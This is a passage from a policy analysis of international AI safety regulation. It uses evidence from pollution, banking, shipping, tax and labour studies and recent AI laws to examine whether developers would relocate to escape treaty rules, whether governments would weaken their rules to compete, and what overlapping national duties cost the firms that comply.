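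These calculations apply to rules that cost money to follow. A prohibition is different, because if A refuses to let a developer train its next model, moving saves the whole value of that model, which could be many billions. Nobody would move a laboratory to get 72 hours instead of 24 to report an incident, but a developer whose licence application had failed might well move.

### A floor narrows only some of the gaps

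Suppose A and B join a treaty, and meeting its floor costs a developer $240 million a year. The rules still apply only to models developed on a party's territory. B has to raise its standards to the floor, so moving from A to B now saves only $60 million a year, or $300 million over five years. A's developer therefore stays. But a country outside the treaty can keep rules that cost $100 million a year to meet, as B's used to. Moving there saves $1 billion over five years, as much as moving to B did before the treaty.

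B's own developers now also have a reason to consider moving outside the treaty. They would save $140 million a year, or $700 million over five years, just short of the $800 million cost of moving. If the parties raised the floor until compliance cost $280 million a year, the five-year saving would be $900 million and they would move. A higher floor therefore discourages moves between parties but encourages moves out of the treaty.

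A ceiling at $240 million would keep A's developer at home, since A would have to cut its rules to the common level. This is an advantage over a floor, but A's protections would be weaker, and developers would still leave if the common rule itself cost them enough. The parties could instead increase what a developer loses by leaving, for example by closing their markets to models from countries with inadequate rules.

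### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have tested this concern most thoroughly for pollution. They use the term "pollution haven effect" for the tendency of strict environmental rules to shift polluting production to countries with lax ones.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. They measured the strictness of environmental rules by what each industry spent on reducing pollution, as a share of the value it added. When that share rose by 1% (from 2% to 2.02%, for instance), net imports rose by 0.2% from Mexico and 0.4% from Canada.

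They suspected these figures were too low. If an industry's dirtiest plants lose out to foreign competitors, the plants that remain are cleaner and the industry's average spending on pollution control falls, which hides the effect. To correct for this, they predicted each industry's costs from the places in the United States where dirty industries cluster. The estimates rose to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada. For the average industry, they attributed to regulation a rise in net imports equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade.

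That effect is noticeable, but it is not an exodus. Trade figures can't show whether any factory moved, because imports also rise when a Mexican competitor expands. Levinson himself later argued that the result shows that imports rose where the gap in strictness between countries was growing, not that high costs caused high imports.

In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed this and many later studies. They found broad support for a pollution haven effect on trade, but the effect is small and concentrated in a few sectors. One study in the review covered 42 countries and 62 sectors from 1996 to 2011, using energy prices as a proxy for carbon taxes. In that study, a 10% larger gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by 0.2%.

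The evidence on where companies put their factories is more mixed. One study found that differences in regulation between American states did not systematically influence where new plants were built. Another found that, within New York State, strict air-pollution rules cut the number of plants moving into a county by nearly 63%. Dechezleprêtre and Sato think regulation likely has more influence on the choice between neighbouring counties because they are similar in most other respects. They found the evidence on foreign investment inconclusive.

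Compliance was also cheap for most of these companies. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and even steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1%. Ederington and Levinson, in a paper with Jenny Minier, found that the industries with the highest pollution costs are also the hardest to move, which is another reason for the weak results. They did find a significant effect in polluting industries that can relocate easily.

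Frontier AI is harder to place on that scale. A data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks, but its product can be delivered online at almost no cost, so a developer could move abroad and still serve its old market. The pollution studies suggest that few developers would leave if safety rules cost them about 1% of revenue. The studies offer little evidence about rules that would stop a model from being trained or sold.

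### Banks and lax supervision

Banks can move business across borders much faster than manufacturers can. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and compared their growth with surveys of each country's bank regulation. Money flowed from countries with strict rules on capital and permitted activities to countries with looser ones. A separate analysis of 301 large banks found that those from strict countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lightly regulated countries.

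Other studies have found similar patterns. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (Temesvary, 2023) used data on 82 countries between 2003 and 2013 and found that American banks were significantly more likely to enter foreign markets with laxer capital and disclosure rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the countries of the banks they bought. These takeovers need not be harmful, since a well-supervised buyer may improve a badly supervised bank, and Karolyi has written that some regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern.

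Lax rules alone did not attract much money, however. Houston and colleagues found a much stronger effect where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. A frontier developer would be at least as selective, because it needs reliable electricity, imported chips, and courts it trusts with assets worth billions. If so, only a few countries are plausible destinations, and a treaty that included them would remove most of the options for escaping its rules, even if a hundred other countries stayed out.

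Ichiue and Lambert (2016), in *Post-crisis International Banking*, found the opposite effect. Using a survey of rules aimed specifically at banks' international operations, they found that tighter rules explained about half of the fall in foreign lending, relative to GDP, after 2007. The difference makes sense if those rules covered what a bank did abroad, because a bank can't avoid such a rule by lending abroad. An AI treaty could similarly make each party regulate its companies' training runs wherever they take place. To escape a strict state's rules, a company would then have to move its legal seat as well as its computing.

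### Ships and flags of convenience

Moving a legal seat can be very easy. In shipping, an owner can put a ship under another country's law by filing papers and paying a fee, without moving the office or the crew. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, a United Nations statistics page, lists Greece, China and Japan as the largest owners at the start of 2026, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as the largest registers. The ten largest open registers, which accept foreign owners, hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

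Moving costs a shipowner almost nothing and loses them no business, so even a small saving from lower taxes or looser crew rules is enough to justify it. If an AI treaty defined a developer's home as the country where its parent company is registered, developers could likewise move their registration for a small saving.

Governments responded by inspecting ships in port. Under regional agreements such as the Paris and Tokyo memoranda, inspectors check foreign ships against the international rules and detain unsafe ones, whatever their flag. The authorities rank flags by their safety records over three years, and ships under badly ranked flags face more inspections. Liberia is on the white list, the top tier, in both rankings, according to Lloyd's List. A register that wants customers now has a reason to keep a good record, though Liberia's rankings don't prove that inspections made its fleet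 safer.

Port inspections are a market-access rule. They work on ships that need those ports, but less well on the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. Lloyd's List reports that these ships are leaving mainstream registries for small and often fake ones. World Ports' *UNCTAD*, a summary of United Nations data, describes a surge in "flag-hopping" as sanctions and regulation tightened. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the International Maritime Organization's legal committee is working on registration guidelines, partly to address the fraud, but they will not be binding.

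A developer that sells subscriptions in Europe and North America needs those big markets, as an ordinary container ship does. A group that publishes its model for anyone to download, or serves only customers in countries outside the treaty, can more easily do without them, like the shadow fleet.

### Where frontier developers are, and why

According to figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also cites a 2024 analysis in which OpenAI put the cost of one five-gigawatt data centre at up to $100 billion.

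Developers won't move their existing data centres, but they can build the next one abroad or rent capacity there for a single training run. Electricity may matter more than regulation in that choice. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that a failure to meet the industry's energy needs might force American developers to relocate overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Two months later OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, in addition to their American sites.

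Researchers are mobile too, but their mobility can keep a company from moving. Some 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and a survey found that a third of early-career workers with AI skills had changed jobs within a year. Such people can easily find another employer, so a laboratory that moved to a country its staff disliked might lose many of them to competitors that stayed behind.

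### Training abroad to avoid copyright law

Copyright provides the clearest sign that law affects where AI companies train. In a consultation in December 2024, the UK government said that leading developers train their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules instead of in Britain. It explained that copyright law applies where the copying happens. A developer that copies British books on a server in Virginia owes nothing for it under British law, while small British firms that can't afford to train overseas have to comply. Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think-tank paper, adds that even Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely outside the UK.

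Both sources wanted the law changed, and Britain's expensive electricity would keep much training away under any copyright law. Still, the case fits the first row of the table closely. The rule depends on where a company trains, moving a training run costs little, and the developer keeps its British customers and its London office. The rule also proved hard to enforce. In 2025 Getty Images, which had sued Stability AI in London for using its photographs, dropped the claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had happened in the UK.

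The EU has tried to avoid this problem. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a recital says this applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Drafters of a safety treaty could likewise make most testing and reporting duties a condition of market access. They would have more trouble with duties that apply during training, such as protecting an unfinished model from theft, because a model can be stolen before anyone offers it for sale.

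### Threats to leave over safety law

Companies have warned that safety laws would drive people away. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, partly because it said the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed it. In September 2025 California passed a lighter law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

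This is only weak evidence that developers tolerate safety law. SB 53 requires far less than the vetoed bill did, and it isn't limited to models trained in California, so moving to Texas might not reduce a developer's obligations. Surveys about relocation are also weak evidence. Abiri cites one in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the reported reasons were shortages of capital and talent.

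In its best-known remark about arbitrage, made in a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) listed the "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws among China's advantages, arguing that these laws burden only one side because they are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones. Abiri reads this as a warning that development will move to places with minimal oversight, which goes further than what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI came closer to that claim in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), where it wrote that developers choose where to train partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, and that investment and talent will follow.

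The White House submission's argument is harder to answer than a threat to leave. A strict state can lose ground even if no company moves, if competitors elsewhere grow faster, just as American imports could rise without any factory moving to Mexico. Competitors can also catch up quickly. Abiri reports that on one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A market-access rule helps in the strict state, because Chinese developers would also have to meet it to sell there, but it doesn't help in third countries.

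Abiri's main reply is that people exaggerate the burden of oversight. China itself has required security assessments for generative AI since 2023, which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40% faster than usual, and those that finished the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy.

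Some of this evidence is persuasive, particularly the point about China. The British figures are less persuasive, because firms that pass a regulator's tests were probably better to begin with. Abiri also concedes that bad regulation can be very expensive, and puts the cost of one American banking law at more than $50 billion a year. The evidence doesn't directly test whether firms relocate, but it suggests that the saving from laxer rules is often smaller than companies say, which makes moving less likely.

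### Products kept out of the EU

Companies that find EU rules too burdensome have more often withheld or delayed products there than moved their laboratories. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing EU competition rules for large platforms, and released them there in 2025. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Meta's AI assistant reached EU users in March 2025, well over a year after its American launch.

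These cases fit the last row of the table, where a company stays where it is and gives up some customers. The laws that concerned Apple and Meta were mostly about competition and personal data. Europeans lost out by getting the products late or not at all, but no development moved to a laxer state as a result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened the same kind of withdrawal in May 2023, when he said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

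For a safety treaty, a developer withholding a product from a strict state is a much smaller problem than a developer moving its laboratory to a laxer one. But withholding a dangerous model from the strict state doesn't protect people there from what the model does elsewhere. Protecting them requires rules in the state where the developer trains the model, or limits on what the developer can obtain.

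### Controlling chips abroad

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to impose such limits outside American territory. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

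The rule is so new that there is little evidence of its effects. But according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The rule on chip sales is meant to slow a rival, but governments could use the same kind of control against a developer that moved to escape safety law. The developer would need tens of thousands of advanced chips in its new country, and a government that controlled their sale could block it. At present the United States largely has that control, because American companies design most of the best chips. If the United States had not joined the treaty, members would have to rely on their control over other steps in the supply chain, such as the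 Dutch production of machines that print the circuits.

### Two proposals to close the exit

Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme in which certified states would ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified states. They could reinforce the ban by refusing to export specialized chips to uncertified states. A developer that moved to an uncertified state would lose its customers in every certified state and might be unable to buy hardware. In the invented example, the lost business could rise from $200 million to many billions.

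Agreements that rely on trade sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under an AI treaty, imposing sanctions could be a condition of certification, so a state that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The organization could also monitor companies for poorer states, so that a lack of inspectors wouldn't keep those states from joining.

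The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers inspecting a headlamp can't see whether an engineer used a foreign model to design it. If somebody in an uncertified state publishes a model for free, there is no sale to block. The ban would work best against large companies that sell AI services openly, which have the most to lose by moving.

The standards would be minimums, so a certified state could adopt stricter rules. Its developers could then move to a laxer certified state and keep full access to the common market. The proposal closes off moves to countries that fall below the minimum, but it leaves in place the difference in rules between parties, which in the example was worth $60 million a year.

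The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more drastic. The institute is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Even in countries that joined, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The parties would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and could go on to disrupt dangerous projects there.

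If this worked, a developer would gain nothing by moving to a non-party, because it could not train a large model there. But the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods too. Researchers can take this knowledge abroad with them, and the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find out if they do.

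Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next country would need perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. In both cases, AI development would continue elsewhere even if no American company moved.

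The articles on the draft's purpose, definitions and institutions don't mention stricter national laws, so a party could keep a lower cap than the treaty's 10^24 operations. If it banned training runs above 10^23, a developer that wanted to use 5 × 10^23 operations could move the project to another party and apply for approval there. The developer couldn't do this for a run above 10^24, because every party would have to forbid it and non-parties would have no chips. The strict party might lose some medium-sized projects, but it would not drive the most dangerous ones abroad.

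## Do governments weaken their rules to compete for AI firms?

A government may weaken its rules because it fears that firms will leave, even if none would. In an early version of a study of labour standards, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) argued that a race to the bottom can start simply because politicians believe lower standards bring investment. In such a race, governments weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep firms. So governments may undercut one another even though there is little evidence that AI developers relocate. Studies of other fields suggest that governments sometimes do this, especially by enforcing their laws less strictly. The two best-known retreats from AI rules in 2026 had several causes, and competition for firms was probably not the main one in either.

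### Two states and a treaty floor

Suppose states A and B each choose between a strict and a weak AI safety law. In this invented example, a strict law is worth 6 points to the state that has it, because it prevents accidents there, and a weak law is worth nothing. If only one state has a weak law, that state also draws investment worth 9 points away from the other. The table gives A's result first.

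| | B strict | B weak |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 6, 6 | −3, 9 |
| A weak | 9, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 6 by staying strict and 9 by weakening its law. If B is weak, A gets −3 by staying strict and 0 by weakening. A does better with a weak law either way, and so does B. Both therefore weaken their laws and get 0, although both would have got 6 by staying strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire 1996) discusses environmental law in those terms.

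A state has reason to weaken its law only if the investment it would gain is worth more than the protection it would lose. If a weaker law attracted only 3 points of investment but gave up 6 points of protection, both states would keep their strict laws.

The governments' decisions depend on how much investment they expect to gain. Suppose they expect 9 points, but no firm would actually move. Both still weaken their laws. The laws are then equally weak, so firms have no reason to move and neither government finds out that it was wrong. A race to weaken laws may therefore have already happened even if few firms have relocated. Companies also have an interest in making governments continue to fear relocation. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, points out that a threat to relocate may be genuine or "just cheap talk".

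Suppose a treaty sets a minimum of 4 points of protection. Investment still moves in proportion to the gap between the laws, so a 2-point gap draws 3 points of investment.

| | B strict | B at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A at the floor | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Both states now choose the floor and get 4 instead of 0. The treaty recovers most of the lost protection, but each state still sets the weakest rules the treaty allows.

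A ceiling at the same level would also leave both states with 4, since neither would have exceeded it. The two models give different results when competition is weak. If the same gap drew only 1 point of investment, both states would keep their strict laws under a floor and get 6, while a ceiling would reduce them to 4. In this game, the fear of a race to the bottom is a reason to set a high floor, but not to forbid stricter laws. A ceiling would help only if governments accepted a higher common rule in exchange for it.

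The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in the 1990s that states stopped from competing over one kind of rule will compete over something else, such as taxes. That might be an improvement for AI safety, because a tax break for a data centre costs the public money but doesn't make the models trained there more dangerous. His argument is a stronger objection to a treaty if a state keeps the treaty's rule in law but competes by not enforcing it.

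### Settling at the floor or copying the strictest market

Federal pollution laws in the United States often set minimum standards that states may exceed, but many states have passed "no more stringent" laws that stop their own agencies from doing so. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and found that economic competition helped them spread. States responded to the policies of neighbouring states and to the costs firms faced in a wider group of economic peers.

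Governments can also weaken their rules for political reasons, without competing for firms. In 2026, Alabama, Tennessee and Utah enacted laws that make it harder for their agencies to set standards stricter than federal ones. Bloomberg Government's *Red States' Sound Science Laws Echo Trump Regulatory Overhaul* (2026) describes these laws as following President Trump's lead.

With car emissions, by contrast, states have copied stricter rules. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter standards than the federal ones if it receives a waiver, and lets other states adopt California's. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have done so, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), which is critical of California's influence. This spread of stricter rules is called the California effect, or the Brussels effect when it starts with EU law. It begins when firms build one product to meet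 the rules of the strictest large market. Other governments then copy those rules, either because firms already comply or because those firms want their local competitors to bear the same cost.

In the two-state game, the first step removes the incentive to weaken the law. A developer that already follows the strict rule everywhere saves nothing in a laxer state, so weakening the law attracts no investment. But this applies mainly to market-access rules, not to rules on training. Copying was also easier in the car example than it usually is, because other states could adopt a finished standard instead of designing their own.

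### Competition over taxes

Tax rates are the easiest place to look for this behaviour, because governments publish them. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2001) used data on 21 countries from 1983 to 1999 to estimate how each government responded when others changed their corporate taxes. They found that governments competed, mainly over the headline rate and the average share of an investment's profit paid in tax. In *Corporate tax competition*, Heimberger (2021) combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found that governments compete, with no consistent sign of bias towards publishing positive results. The estimates varied with how researchers weighted each country's rivals.

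Some of the ways governments compete are hard to see. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) uses the accounts of more than 40,000 affiliates of multinational companies in the EU. The average tax rate these companies actually paid fell faster than the headline rate, and changes in what counts as taxable profit explain 24% of the fall. An AI treaty that fixed only the most visible rules could likewise leave governments free to compete over definitions and exemptions.

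In 2021, more than 130 countries responded to tax competition by agreeing on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals. Each country may charge more.

It is less clear whether governments would treat safety rules as they treat taxes. A finance ministry can count the revenue lost to a tax cut, but the danger of a weaker safety rule may go unnoticed until there is an accident. That could make governments quicker to weaken safety rules than to cut taxes, but voters may punish them more severely for an accident than for lost revenue.

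### Competition over workers' rights

*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) examines whether a country's respect for workers' rights falls when it falls in other countries, using data on 135 countries over 17 years. The index it uses counts 37 kinds of violation, such as restrictions on strikes and unions, and separates the law from what happens in practice.

For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati calculated the average score of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight. Because countries influence one another, a simple correlation can't show which country is reacting to which. They dealt with this partly by predicting the other countries' standards from those countries' own characteristics, such as their economies, which should not directly affect the first country's standards.

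The 2011 version covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. It found that a fall of one standard deviation in standards elsewhere led a country to lower its own by 3.8%. The published version also found that countries follow one another. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in legislation, and strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

This is decent evidence that governments react to one another, but weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because the same correlation would appear if countries were copying each other's improvements. Davies and Vadlamannati answer that standards were falling over the period, which makes a downward race the more likely explanation. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) thought earlier researchers had concluded too much. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, they tested only whether governments follow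 when their competitors' practices get worse, and defined competitors as countries that export similar goods in large volumes. They found no race to the bottom in two samples that covered most of the world over nearly three decades.

Their criticism of the earlier designs is sound, but they tested only competition for export markets, and a government worried about losing an AI developer is competing for investment. Olney (2010), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, tested competition for investment using laws that protect employees from dismissal. The study found that weaker protection attracted foreign investment, especially the kinds that move easily, and that countries undercut one another's protections.

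Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also discuss "regulatory chill", in which competition stops governments from raising standards but doesn't lead them to lower existing ones. This may be the bigger danger for frontier AI, since most countries have few rules on it to weaken. It is also hard to measure, because researchers would have to count the laws that competition kept governments from passing.

### Competition over pollution enforcement

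American pollution control resembles a treaty floor more closely than taxes or labour law do, because the federal government sets minimum standards and the states do much of the inspecting and fining. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) compared each state's yearly enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 with that of the states it competes with for investment. In a race to the bottom, states would relax enforcement when their rivals relaxed it but would not respond when their rivals got tougher. Konisky found that states reacted in both directions, which fits a race to the top about as well as a race to the bottom.

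Earlier results had also conflicted. Neal Woods found the one-sided pattern in mining enforcement, while Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that states followed rivals with stricter policies and ignored those with laxer ones. Konisky then tested whether states with small, slow-growing or polluting economies were more likely to race, and found modest evidence for small economies but little for the other two.

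Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement against air pollution and surface mining in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and this time found robust evidence of the one-sided pattern. The new study deserves more weight than Konisky's first because it covers more than twice as many years and he had been one of the doubters. But the two studies only partly overlap in the laws they cover, so the new one doesn't overturn the earlier result on water and hazardous waste.

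*Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, based on a survey of state environmental managers, reports that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. Fear of losing firms is therefore a plausible motive for weakening rules, though regulators may worry about the effects on industry without becoming more lenient.

The labour and pollution studies both suggest that an AI treaty needs to check enforcement as well as the wording of national laws. A state could write the treaty's 72-hour deadline for incident reports into law, then employ nobody to read the reports or to fine developers that file late.

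Nobody can yet run this kind of study on frontier AI because there are few developers and even fewer laws. The evidence so far consists of individual government decisions, which usually have mixed motives.

### The Brussels effect since 2022

In August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would spread abroad. They expected large American companies to offer some EU-compliant products worldwide, particularly those the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. They also expected other governments to adopt similar laws.

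The prediction about companies remains mostly untested, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of the large American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting them, although Meta refused. That is compatible with a Brussels effect, but several of these companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so it is hard to know how much the EU changed what they do.

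Governments have a mixed record of copying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. Colorado passed the closest American counterpart in 2024 but replaced it two years later.

American states have copied California's rules for frontier models more visibly than the EU's. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that differed markedly from California's law. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the two into line. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Copying a large state does not always make a law stricter. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York narrowed its law to the most capable models and put most of the duties on large developers, while keeping a shorter deadline for incident reports.

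### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to apply. It postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also permanently reduced some duties. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level, and more small and medium-sized firms may file simplified documents.

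The official explanation for the delay, given in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. This is a good reason, because a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement if the standard for it is unfinished.

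Late standards don't explain the permanent changes, though. In the recitals, the EU justified those by citing the burden on smaller firms and, in one passage on overlapping product rules, competitiveness and innovation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, and the US government had been pressing the EU over its digital rules. Concern about competitiveness clearly played some part, but much of it was about helping firms already in Europe to grow rather than competing with another government to attract a developer.

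Two details suggest that this was not a simple race to the bottom. The postponement does not cover the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the part that matters most to frontier developers. The same regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

A treaty floor with a fixed starting date would have made the postponement a breach. Governments could not have used late standards as an excuse, but companies would have faced duties that they had no settled way to meet. Drafters could allow a short delay when an outside body confirms that the standards are missing.

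### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination when AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops that duty and relies on existing anti-discrimination law, according to DLA Piper (2026). Companies must now tell people when they use AI in such decisions.

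Some of the pressure came from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled.

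The lawsuits may explain the timing, but doubts about the original law predate them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis had reservations when he signed it in 2024, and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

Competition for firms was also a stated motive. The governor's announcement, quoted in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026), said the bill would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship". But the old law covered any company doing business in Colorado, so if fear of losing firms influenced the decision, few firms might actually have left. There is no clear sign that Colorado was responding to a particular state weakening its rules, as it would in the two-state game.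 Its own politicians' doubts, followed by federal pressure, seem enough to explain the decision.

White House AI adviser David Sacks said that differing state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). Like OpenAI's complaint about state laws, this is a worry about falling behind China, and it would remain even if developers could not relocate. A treaty floor could ease this worry, but only if the United States and China both joined and each could check that the other was complying.

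### New York and Illinois pass frontier laws

Federal threats and competition for firms were not enough to stop New York and Illinois from regulating. New York's governor signed the state's frontier law on 19 December 2025, eight days after the executive order. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, less than two months after Colorado's retreat. Its law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

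These laws were easier to pass than Colorado's. They apply only to a few very large developers, whereas Colorado's reached employers, lenders and many other businesses that used AI. The three states' definitions and requirements are also nearly identical, and OpenAI supported the shared approach, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York and Illinois have large, varied economies and host little frontier development, so they risked less by angering developers.

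California had much more to lose. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, although his main stated objection was that the bill targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people use them. A year later he signed a less strict law. This may be the best American example of regulatory chill in frontier AI. If fear of losing developers influenced him, it delayed and softened California's law but did not prevent one.

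## What differing national rules cost firms that comply

Even if no developer relocates and no government weakens its law, a developer that sells in many countries has to follow many laws at once. A treaty that sets only minimum rules lets every party add its own, and critics say complying with all the additions is expensive. The cost depends on whether the added duties repeat one another, differ only in degree or contradict one another. The frontier AI laws passed so far mostly repeat one another, and the developers they cover can afford the duplication. Much of the cost that industry complains about seems to fall on other companies, which a frontier treaty would not regulate.

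### Duplicate, graded and conflicting duties

Duplicate duties make a firm repeat much the same work for each state, as when Japan and Brazil each require their own biological-weapons test. Graded duties, such as reporting deadlines, differ only in strictness, so a firm that meets the strictest has met them all.

Duties conflict when no single course of action can satisfy them all. Suppose one state requires developers to publish every security weakness in a model within 30 days, and another forbids them to publish a weakness before they have fixed it. A developer that needs 40 days to fix a weakness will break one law or the other, because a web page reaches both countries.

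| Invented figures, $ millions a year | 1 state | 5 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: each state requires its own $3 million test | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Graded: one state wants reports in 72 hours, and some later ones want 24 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflicting: some states require early publication, and others forbid it | 1 | No lawful way to serve all five | No lawful way to serve all twenty |

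The cost of duplicate duties grows in proportion to the number of states. With graded duties, the developer pays $1 million for staff who can meet a 72-hour deadline or $2 million for staff who can meet a 24-hour one, and each new state then adds only the cost of reading another law. With conflicting duties, the developer loses whatever it earned in the markets it has to leave, which could be far more than $60 million.

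States need to settle on one rule only where their laws conflict, and only on the point in conflict. They can do this by adopting a common rule or a clause that decides whose law prevails. They can eliminate duplicate tests by accepting one another's results, and where duties differ only in strictness, a developer can comply without their help by meeting the strictest one. A firm can also avoid some conflicts by treating each country's customers differently. For example, a developer can keep Brazilian users' records for five years and delete Japanese users' records after one, if it pays for two systems.

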